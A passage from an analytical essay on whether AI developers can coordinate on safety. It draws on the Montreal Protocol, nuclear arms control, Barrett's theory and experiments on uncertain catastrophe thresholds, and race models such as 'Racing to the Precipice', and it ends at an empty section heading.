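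Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and many other products. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine. Two other scientists had already theorised that chlorine there would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), a former chief American negotiator on ozone, recalls a "firestorm" of criticism from scientists and businesses.

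Many people acted on the theory anyway. Benedick told the American Physical Society that between 1976 and 1978, millions of American consumers stopped buying CFC sprays, before the government regulated them. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer, without proof that it did. In March 1985, 28 countries agreed in Vienna to share information and monitor CFCs, though not yet to limit them. This was two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

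The hole was a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. A British team found that springtime levels had fallen about 40 percent below those of the 1960s, but hesitated to publish because the findings seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because programmers had set the computers to reject readings so far below the models' predictions. Formal negotiations on CFC limits opened in December 1986, and dozens of countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper and 28 months after news of the hole.

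Accounts differ on whether the hole was the alarm that produced the treaty. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the negotiations as "spurred on" by its discovery, and the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) treats the 1985 report as proof that CFCs were to blame. But Benedick recalls that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it didn't fit their models and might have had a natural cause. Firm evidence against CFCs came only in March 1988, six months after the signing.

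The ozone hole probably sped up an effort that was already well under way. Benedick may have wanted the treaty to look like an act of foresight, and the hole could easily have frightened ministers and voters who weren't following the dispute over its cause. But consumers, Congress and the governments at Vienna had all acted before they heard of it. The 1988 findings had a clearer effect. Governments, which by then had a treaty to strengthen, extended it from 8 chemicals to more than 90 and phased out the original ones faster than anyone at Montreal had thought possible.

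The treaty also gave countries a selfish reason to join. Otherwise, each country would have been tempted to keep using CFCs while others protected the ozone layer for everybody. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the main incentive was a ban on trade between members and non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank, until joining became hard to refuse.

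Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would lose 3 points by giving up CFCs and 10 points by losing the whole world market for its refrigerators and air conditioners. If members make up a tenth of that market, the country loses only 1 point by staying out, so it stays out. Once members make up more than 30 percent, it would lose more than 3 points by staying out, so it is better off joining. The trade ban therefore turned something like a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough.

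Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. Chemical companies had less to lose than it first seemed, because the treaty created a market for replacements and the firms that made CFCs were best placed to supply it. A coalition of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986, before the formal talks began. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes.

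The low cost of restraint was much harder to see in advance. European governments, Japan and the Soviet Union argued that alternatives to CFCs didn't exist or would cost too much. Benedick and his colleagues came across an official European negotiating instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. Barrett thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight, though he calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable" because ozone loss harmed every country and replacing CFCs turned out to cost fairly little.

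### Nuclear weapons

The last precedent that Time could find for the biologists' moratorium was from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. Leó Szilárd, a leader of that effort, had patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and foreseen its use in explosives. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) describes how he got the British government to keep the patent secret, and how he and his allies later persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold sensitive papers. Yet in 1939 he and Albert Einstein also wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might build atomic bombs and to suggest that the United States pursue them. Szilárd's fear of a German bomb led him to argue both for restraint in publishing and for joining the race.

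After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, nobody could doubt what the weapon did or that everyone else knew. This common knowledge didn't stop the arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Hiroshima had shown every government how terrible the bomb was, but also how much power it gave to whoever had it. Grace adds that it wasn't clear what the equivalent of leaving the building when a fire alarm sounds would have been.

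The Cuban missile crisis comes closer to a fire alarm. In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy announced the discovery on television and ordered a naval blockade. For several days the two governments were close to nuclear war, and each knew that the other knew it. Messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. That August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

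Both agreements also required little sacrifice. A hotline takes away no weapons, and each side gains if the other can quickly clear up a misunderstanding. The test ban required more, but it left both sides free to test underground, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests without sending inspectors. Radioactive fallout had also made atmospheric tests unpopular.

The superpowers had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958 but could not agree on inspections, even after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States carried out more tests after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 than before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union had far fewer weapons than the United States when it backed down over Cuba, and it spent the next two decades building many thousands more. The crisis made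 both sides more eager to avoid an accidental war, but it did little to reduce what each expected to gain from a larger arsenal.

### Are these cases typical?

Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer are famous partly because people agreed to do something about them. If Berg had ignored Pollack's warning and everyone else had carried on, the experiments would have done no harm, and nobody would now be writing about the warning. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* calls historical cases of such self-governance rare. It found six that somewhat resembled AI, including Asilomar and the physicists' secrecy of 1939.

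Less successful efforts are easy to find. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but Barrett notes that by 2004 they had risen 32 percent. We therefore can't infer from a few successes how often early warnings work. AI Impacts raised the same problem about early efforts to reduce unfamiliar risks. If successes are scarce, the reason could be that few people try or that most who try fail, and only the second would be a reason for pessimism about AI.

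The successes do show that people can act without waiting for a disaster. The biologists stopped before anyone was hurt, and governments limited CFCs before they had proof. This counts against the view that a group won't act without an alarm, and it supports Grace's picture of worry spreading from a few people to many.

### What Yudkowsky can still claim

His advice not to wait for an alarm holds up fairly well, since Pollack, Molina and Rowland didn't wait for one either. These cases also give little reason to expect that some event will settle the argument about AI in time. The ozone hole was a dramatic warning, but scientists still disputed its cause for almost three years. An arms race followed Hiroshima even though the bombing had left no doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

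Yudkowsky can also point to how little the parties gave up when they did agree. The biologists delayed some experiments, and the superpowers moved their tests underground. The CFC makers gave up a large business, but they had another to replace it. A leading AI company that slowed down alone would risk its main product, and a government that did so might believe it was risking its security. These cases give no reason to think that evidence and argument alone would persuade them to accept losses on that scale.

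Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and a treaty to limit them, which would be a very long time in AI. Grace says in a note that she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects coordinated action on it will come too late.

A gradual response also depends on visible signs of the danger as it grows. Benedick explains that chlorine over Antarctica rose for decades from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion, and more than tripled without any visible effect on the ozone. When it passed about 2 parts per billion, the springtime ozone collapsed. Until then, someone who measured only the ozone would have had no reason to worry.

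## Why does an unknown danger threshold make cooperation harder?

Nobody knew where the danger threshold for Antarctic ozone was until the atmosphere had passed it. AI may have a danger threshold too, a point beyond which continued development causes a catastrophe or sharply raises the risk of one. One might expect rivals to hold back if they know that such a point lies ahead.

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) found that whether countries would hold back from a dangerous level of warming depends heavily on how precisely they know where the threshold is. If they know exactly, and the catastrophe would be bad enough, each country wants to stay on the safe side as long as the others do. If they are too unsure, each usually does better by carrying on as before, even if they are all frightened. An alarm that showed only that danger lay somewhere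 ahead might therefore do much less to make AI developers hold back than one that showed where the danger began.

### Ten players and a catastrophe

Suppose ten players each decide how many units to give to a common fund, losing 1 point for each unit they give. If the fund falls short of the total needed to prevent a catastrophe, every player loses 30 points. A unit might stand for a cut in a country's emissions or a few weeks of delay by an AI company.

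First, suppose everyone knows that 100 units will prevent the catastrophe and 99 won't. If nine players give 10 each, the tenth can give 10 and lose 10 points, or give nothing and lose 30, so everyone giving 10 is a Nash equilibrium. Everyone giving nothing is another, because a player acting alone would have to spend 100 points to avoid losing 30. This is an assurance game with ten players, which Barrett calls a coordination game. If a player expects the others either all to give 10 or all to give nothing, the player should give 10 when the chance that they all give 10 is above one-third.

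Now suppose the total needed is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 150 units. Once the fund holds 50, each further unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100. That is worth 3 points to the group but only 0.30 to the player who gives the unit and loses 1 point by doing so. If everyone gave 15, the fund would reach 150 and each player would lose 15 points instead of 30. But a player who then switched to giving nothing would save 15 points and face a 15 percent chance of losing 30, an expected loss of only 4.5. The same reasoning applies to every player, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma in which the fund stays empty and they all lose 30.

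The average total needed is 100 units in both versions. When the players don't know the exact figure, they want a bigger fund, with 15 units from each instead of 10, but each of them chooses to give nothing. Barrett found the same pattern in his model of countries cutting emissions.

A player who cheats by giving one unit too few brings on the whole catastrophe if everyone knows the threshold, but if they don't, the same player makes it only slightly more likely and bears just a tenth of the added harm. Barrett suggested, "with tongue in cheek", that countries could solve the problem by building a Doomsday Machine, programmed to set off a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a specified level.

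A little uncertainty doesn't prevent cooperation. In the example, a player who gives one unit less saves 1 point but loses, on average, 30 points divided by the width of the range. The loss is larger than the saving as long as the range is narrower than 30 units. So if the players knew that the total needed was between 90 and 110, everyone giving 11 would be an equilibrium. A worse catastrophe would also help, but for the range from 50 to 150, each player would have to lose at least 100 points in it.

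A known threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In Barrett's example of 20 countries, cutting emissions also slows gradual warming, which benefits them all. As a group, the countries do best to stay below the threshold if each would lose at least 50 points by crossing it. But even when all the others do their full share, a country will do its own only if it would lose at least about 421 points from a crossing. If the loss is between these two values, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma even though they know exactly where the threshold is.

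### Not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be

Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe matters much less in Barrett's theory. Suppose the ten players know that they need 100 units but think the catastrophe is equally likely to take 10 points or 50 from each of them. The expected loss is still 30, so players who care only about averages will behave as before.

Barrett's example is the Millennium Bug. People knew that older computer programs might fail when the year changed to 2000, but they didn't know how much damage the failures would do. The date gave everyone the same deadline. The feared catastrophe never came, and Barrett notes that we will never know whether the preparations prevented it or the danger had been exaggerated.

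People often argue about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or a lesser catastrophe. If Barrett is right, finding out at what level of ability the danger begins might do more to help developers cooperate than settling that argument. But the countries in his model all expect the same loss, and AI developers don't. A developer that expected to lose 5 points in the catastrophe would refuse to give 10 to prevent it, even if it knew the threshold exactly, so severity still matters when developers disagree about the average loss.

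### The experiments

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups could avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Each student started with €40 and played in a group of six. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, but they could not communicate. They kept their remaining money if the account reached €120; otherwise each had a 90 percent chance of losing it. If everyone paid €2 a round, each would keep €20, but if no one paid anything, each could expect to keep €4. Only five of the ten groups reached €120, though everyone knew the target. Barrett attributes the failures to the ban on communication, which real negotiators don't face.

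Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, allowed some communication and varied what the players knew. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten, and ten groups played each version of the game. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15, or an amount between €10 and €20 in the versions where the loss was uncertain. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

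| What the players knew | Chips needed | Average chips contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | Between 100 and 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | Between 100 and 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, a spinning wheel chose it, but 16 of the 20 groups contributed fewer than 100 chips, the lowest possible threshold, and so were certain to miss it. The other four had a 7 to 20 percent chance of reaching the threshold, and all four missed it. The players were not entirely selfish, since many contributed their ten cheap chips, which was more than the theory predicted. But even if everyone had done so, a group would have reached only the bottom of the range.

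The players who didn't know the threshold also proposed higher contributions, averaging 166 chips compared with 152 where players knew both the threshold and the loss, and they pledged slightly more. But 82 percent of them then contributed less than they had pledged, while 98 percent of players who knew the threshold contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Players told the experimenters that they had made proposals partly to get others to contribute. An AI company that publicly calls for restraint might have the same motive, and might be sincere while still planning to do less than its share.

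Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty groups could tolerate in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Each expensive chip cost a player €0.95, net of the €0.05 returned. By the reasoning in the ten-player example, cooperation could last only if €15 divided by the width of the range of possible thresholds was at least €0.95, so the range could be no wider than 15.8 chips.

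The results changed sharply at about that width. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups contributed enough to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. When it lay between 140 and 160, or between 135 and 165, every group failed. (The paper's figures for a known threshold and for the range from 100 to 200 are the same as in 2012, so it probably reused those groups.)

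### Do the results hold up?

Later experiments had more mixed results. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg and other colleagues found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that uncertainty generally made cooperation harder. Groups did especially badly when they didn't know the odds of the possible thresholds. This is closer to the situation with AI, where nobody can calculate those odds. However, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a 2024 paper on a game about a colony on Mars, notes that some other studies found no significant difference between known and unknown odds.

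Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, repeated the Magdeburg game in Vienna with a few changes and found that uncertainty about the threshold had no significant effect on how much groups contributed or how often they reached it. They could not fully explain why their result differed from the Magdeburg one. Their players mostly kept their pledges, and their experiment left out the five practice rounds in which the Magdeburg players could learn how others behaved.

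The price of the chips may partly explain the different results. The expensive chips in Vienna cost €0.50 instead of €1, which by Barrett and Dannenberg's formula raises the tolerable range from about 16 chips to 33. One of the two uncertain ranges in Vienna was 140 to 160, which under the theory should not have harmed cooperation. But the other was 100 to 200, which should have made cooperation collapse and apparently didn't. With only ten groups in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but probably not a collapse like the one in Magdeburg.

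The evidence therefore suggests that not knowing the threshold usually makes cooperation harder, as Barrett predicts, and can destroy it. There is less support for his sharp dividing line between levels of uncertainty that permit cooperation and levels that prevent it, because people who trust one another's promises seem able to cooperate under more uncertainty than his theory allows.

### Can early warnings help?

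Climate scientists have looked for signs that a tipping point is near, such as "critical slowing down", in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Such a warning could narrow the range of possible thresholds, and in Barrett's theory a narrow enough range would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds of a version of Milinski's game. Each player had $40 and could make proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before round 6, a third of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156,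 and another third that it was between $108 and $132.

On average, groups that knew the threshold had a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42 percent for those that stayed uncertain throughout. The vaguer warning made no difference (38 percent). The more precise warning raised the chance to 61 percent, but with ten groups in each version, this gain was not statistically significant.

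Even the groups that got the precise warning mostly gambled. They would have been safe if each player had given $22 in total, but only two of the ten groups gave that much. Most aimed for a group total of about $120, the middle of the range, which left them with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Developers who planned their safety work around the middle estimate of when AI will become dangerous would be taking a similar gamble.

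Uncertainty hurt cooperation less here than in Magdeburg. The players had ten rounds to see whether others were keeping their word. Also, the range of possible thresholds began at zero, so every dollar gave some protection, whereas in Magdeburg the first 100 chips gave none.

Real warnings can also miss a tipping point or signal one that doesn't exist. They become more precise as the tipping point gets closer, when there is less time to respond and a quick response costs more. Barrett and Dannenberg think warnings would still help people prepare to live with the consequences.

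Critical slowing down has no clear equivalent in AI. Developers can test whether a model has a dangerous skill, but they can't tell from the result how many further improvements would bring catastrophe. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, a warning seemed to help when it placed the threshold within 10 percent of the true average, but not when it placed it within 30 percent. Researchers have no agreed scale for measuring whether AI is within 10 percent of a danger threshold.

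Someone would also have to pay for the research. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models players who can pay to learn the threshold before deciding whether to contribute. It proves that the information is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing, because it only helps that player decide whether to contribute, and the player's valuation leaves out the benefit to everyone else. A company acting only in its own interest would therefore spend too little on finding out where the danger begins. When players in the model shared what they learned with their groups, cooperation took hold at lower levels of risk. False information reduced cooperation, and a large campaign of it could bring cooperation close to collapse.

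Cooperation also improves when people can see who is informed. In *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), letting players choose to learn an uncertain threshold privately raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. Letting them see whether their partner had chosen to learn it raised the rate by another 11 points. Without that information, a player who knows the threshold can't be sure the other player knows it too, which is again the problem of common knowledge.

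### How much is AI like climate change?

Fernández Domingos and colleagues list the spread of AI alongside climate change and pandemics as a dilemma of this kind. AI does fit the pattern, because a company that releases a more capable model earns money now, while any catastrophe would come later and fall on everyone. A company that waits bears the whole loss itself but shares the added safety with its rivals, so each has a reason to leave the waiting to others. Nobody knows, either, how far AI can advance before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

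AI could be a harder problem than climate change. Cuts in emissions add up, so a country that does more can compensate for one that does less. But if a single developer can build a system that causes a catastrophe, other developers' caution can't make up for it. Carlsson and colleagues tested a game like this, in which every player had to reach the threshold separately. Groups were highly successful when they knew the threshold but almost certain to fail when they didn't, although the same uncertainty did no significant harm when contributions added up. Pledges improved the chances of success, particularly when players had to reach the threshold separately. If the danger comes instead from how widely capable AI spreads, developers' restraint would add up more like cuts in emissions do.

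The small number of frontier developers should make cooperation easier, partly because each has fewer rivals to watch. In Barrett's model, a treaty between two or three countries can hold even without the threat of a catastrophe. When there are fewer players, each may also bear more of the harm. If three players in the earlier example shared the total loss of 300 points, each would stand to lose 100. With the threshold anywhere from 50 to 150, each unit a player gave would then save that player 1 point on average, which is exactly what the player gave up. But this may not apply to AI companies, because most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt don't work for them.

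The leaders of an AI company and their families would presumably die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, whereas a rich country can hope that the worst effects of climate change will fall on poorer ones. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if a possible loss is unlimited, it is worth doing almost anything to make it less likely. Barrett points out that each country should then act even if no other does, so there would be no collective-action problem. But he doesn't think people behave this way, and cites Kenneth Arrow's observation that they plainly don't treat their own lives as infinitely valuable.

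Even a developer who feared death above everything might keep racing. If a rival will cross the danger threshold regardless, the developer saves no one by stopping, and they may believe their own AI would be safer than the rival's.

AI also changes much faster than the climate. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, which gives scientists time to improve their estimates and governments time to try again after a failed treaty. AI companies release new models every few months. A warning five years before a climate tipping point would be late, but companies could release several generations of models in the five years before a danger threshold in AI.

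### What if there is no threshold?

People broadly agree that the climate has tipping points, but they disagree about whether AI has a danger threshold. Some expect the harm to grow gradually, and others think developers will fix problems as they appear. If harm grows gradually, rivals have no clear point at which to stop. In Barrett's theory, this leaves them in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because a little less restraint always does only a little more damage.

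In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) found a more hopeful result among 256 fishers in Colombia. In groups of four, the fishers caught fish for money from a shared stock of 50 and could talk as they played. Some groups knew that a climate event might make the stock recover much more slowly if it fell below 28 fish, but not whether the event had happened. They fished less than groups that faced no such danger, and cooperation didn't break down. The result doesn't contradict Barrett, because these fishers knew where the threshold would be and were unsure only whether it existed. It suggests that people can act cautiously over a danger that may not exist, at least if they can talk and know where the threshold would be.

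Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an unknown threshold than when there is none. Telling developers that AI has a danger threshold, even an unknown one, could therefore help. But people tend to be optimistic about unknown limits. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), the published version of Dannenberg's experiment, describes earlier studies in which people who were less certain about the size of a shared resource were more likely to overestimate it and take too much.

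Without a warning, developers may learn about the threshold only by moving forward and finding that they haven't crossed it yet. Suppose the leading developer gains 1 point for each step forward in ability, and each of ten developers would again lose 30 points in a catastrophe. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps, the first step has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The leader's expected loss is 0.30 points, which is less than the 1 point it gains, so it takes the step. But the expected loss to all ten developers is 3 points, so as a group they would be better off stopping immediately.

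Each safe step rules out one place where the threshold could have been, which makes the next step riskier. After 50 safe steps, the next one has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe, even though the developer has a long safety record. The leader's expected loss from taking another step reaches 1 point only when 30 steps remain. A selfish but perfectly rational leader would stop there, after taking a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

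Now suppose the leader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that no threshold exists. Each safe step also makes it more likely that there is none. The risk of the next step starts at 1 in 200 and never rises above 1 in 101, so the leader's expected loss from each step stays below 0.30 points and it takes all 100 steps. The ten developers together would still have done better not to take even the first step, which had an expected loss of 1.5 points for a gain of 1.

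## How does competition push developers below the level of safety they want?

The developer in the last example could decide only whether to take another step. Developers also decide how carefully to take it, and a close rival gives them a reason to be less careful than they would like.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it.

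### How the model works

Each team has a capability, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race.

The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

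A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 finds the rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company might admire its rival and still have high enmity in this sense if coming second would ruin it.

A team without rivals would choose a safety level of 1, because it would win anyway. Any lower level is a result of competition.

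### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose team A's capability is 0.2 higher than team B's, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, B can win by choosing just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth about 0.3 to B. If B loses, A has a 50 percent chance of success, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to B. B therefore chooses the lower safety level and wins, because that is worth more to it than losing to a safer A.

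A therefore has to be less careful. If A chooses a safety level of 0.4, B can win only by choosing one below 0.2, which makes winning worth less than 0.2 to B. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so B no longer gains by overtaking A, and A doesn't need to lower its safety level further.

More generally, if A's safety level is s, its lead is d and enmity is e, B gains nothing by overtaking as long as

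s − d ≤ s(1 − e), so s × e ≤ d, so s ≤ d/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so A wins with a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

The race is worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B. If both had taken every precaution, A would have won safely and both would have been better off, with A getting 1 and B getting 0.5. But if A did take every precaution, B could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which is better for B than the 0.5 it gets when A wins safely.

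If the two teams are equally capable and have any enmity at all, the safety level falls to 0 and disaster is certain. At any level above 0, either team could win outright by being slightly less careful than the other. This happens even if neither team is reckless or hateful. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, each team would much rather see the other succeed than see a disaster.

### When teams know less

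Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less about one another. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters more than skipping precautions, which can raise a team's score by at most 1.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The extra danger costs the team something only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

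s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n), up to 1.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', it chooses

s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to 1.

Weak teams take the most risk in this case. They seldom win, so they seldom pay for their carelessness.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
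|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity never makes the race safer in this model. More teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. The danger then comes from a weak team winning, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

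### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Learning about a rival can make a race less safe. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, where the maximum is 2. If each knows only its own capability, the leader assumes it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.95. If it learns how close the other team is, it lowers its safety level to 0.1.

The same knowledge can make a leader more careful. If two developers have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a leader that knows only its own capability fears that it is behind and chooses a safety level of 0.45. Once it learns that it is 0.8 ahead, it chooses 0.8. In the last row of the table, this gain in safety outweighs the loss when leaders discover a close rival, so the race is safer when everyone knows everyone's capability.

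The race is safest when teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers today can compare released models on shared tests, though they know less about what their rivals are still training.

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. If m is 0, both states are equally likely to win, whatever their scores. If m is 4, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 69 percent of the time, and if m is 40, it wins almost always.

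In the model, states take more precautions when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners isn't worth the danger if it barely improves their odds. For two equally capable states that know each other's strength, the equations give a safety level of 2/(m × e), up to 1. With enmity (e) of 0.5, they take every precaution when m is 4, but choose a safety level of only 0.1 when m is 40 and luck matters less.

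Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and safer when m was lower. So whether AI developers should reveal their progress to one another depends on how much a small lead is worth, which nobody has measured.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of that race. After the Sputnik satellite launch, by contrast, the United States knew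 correctly that its rival was slightly ahead, and it sped up its own space programme. These cases don't test the theory, since the researchers chose one for each prediction.

Races can also become more decisive as they go on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much an extra dollar would help. By 1942, American officials could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and they spent heavily on it. This is another reason to worry about an alarm that concerns only timing. If everyone learned that a known method would soon produce AGI, a small lead would seem more valuable, and developers would have more reason to cut corners.

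In the races described so far, only the winner could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which both states' tests are dangerous. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version probably fits AI better, since several companies are training powerful models at once.

### What people did in a simulated race

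*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose payoffs were described earlier, tested how people behave in a race between two companies, each run by one player. Of the 471 people who joined online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied for first split the prize.

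A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

The researchers had publicly registered two main predictions: that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that people who liked gambling would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added after seeing the first two groups' results.

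The clearest other pattern was that players responded to their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, depending on the statistical model. At the upper figure, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe would go to about 70 percent.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant after adjusting for the player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding is best treated as a hypothesis to test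 in another experiment.

Theory gives some support to the idea that laggards take more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the trailing team is always less careful than the leader when information is public. In the earlier example, the trailing team, B, chooses a safety level of 0.2, while the leader, A, chooses 0.4. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that a laggard won't use a risky technology before catching up if the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable.

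The experiment also can't show that competition made anyone act less safely, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group who developed the technology alone. The unsafe option paid more in every round, so some people might have chosen it even without a race.

Unlike these players, firms also have boards, regulators and reputations, and far more than a few pounds at stake. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so staying just behind was a good way to avoid danger. In the 90 percent group, a player who chose Safe once and Unsafe after that would expect 16.6 points against a rival who always chose Unsafe. A player who also always chose Unsafe would expect only 6.8, because the two would tie and both would risk a setback. A firm could not protect itself by staying behind in a race to a catastrophic AI, because the rival's AI would harm it too.

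### Is the prisoner's dilemma the wrong picture?

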